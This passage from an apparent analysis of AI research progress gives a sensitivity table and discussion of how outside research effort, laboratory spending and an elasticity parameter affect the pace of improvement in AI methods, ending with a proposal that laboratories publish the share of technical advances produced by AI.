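| λ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +1.9% to +7.9% |
| Change in pace, all three together | −3.2% | +4.9% | +38.3% | |

The result is most sensitive to outside effort (*sE*), then to the laboratories' own spending. A one-percentage-point change in either has the same effect, but *sE* has a wider plausible range. The elasticity, λ, matters less around the middle case, but a higher value enlarges losses as well as gains. With λ at 0.8, the low case would be −12.2% instead of −3.2%.

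These figures cover only methods. If methods supply 42% of the frontier's growth and training compute doesn't change, the effects on overall growth in the three cases are −1.3%, +2.1% and +16%. The high case needs several favourable conditions at once, including laboratories spending more while giving away more. An effect as small as the middle case would be almost impossible to see in benchmark scores, since METR's estimates for a single company range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

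The laboratories themselves could narrow the range for *s*. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, and the records used to calculate that share could also show how many advances began with someone else's published work.
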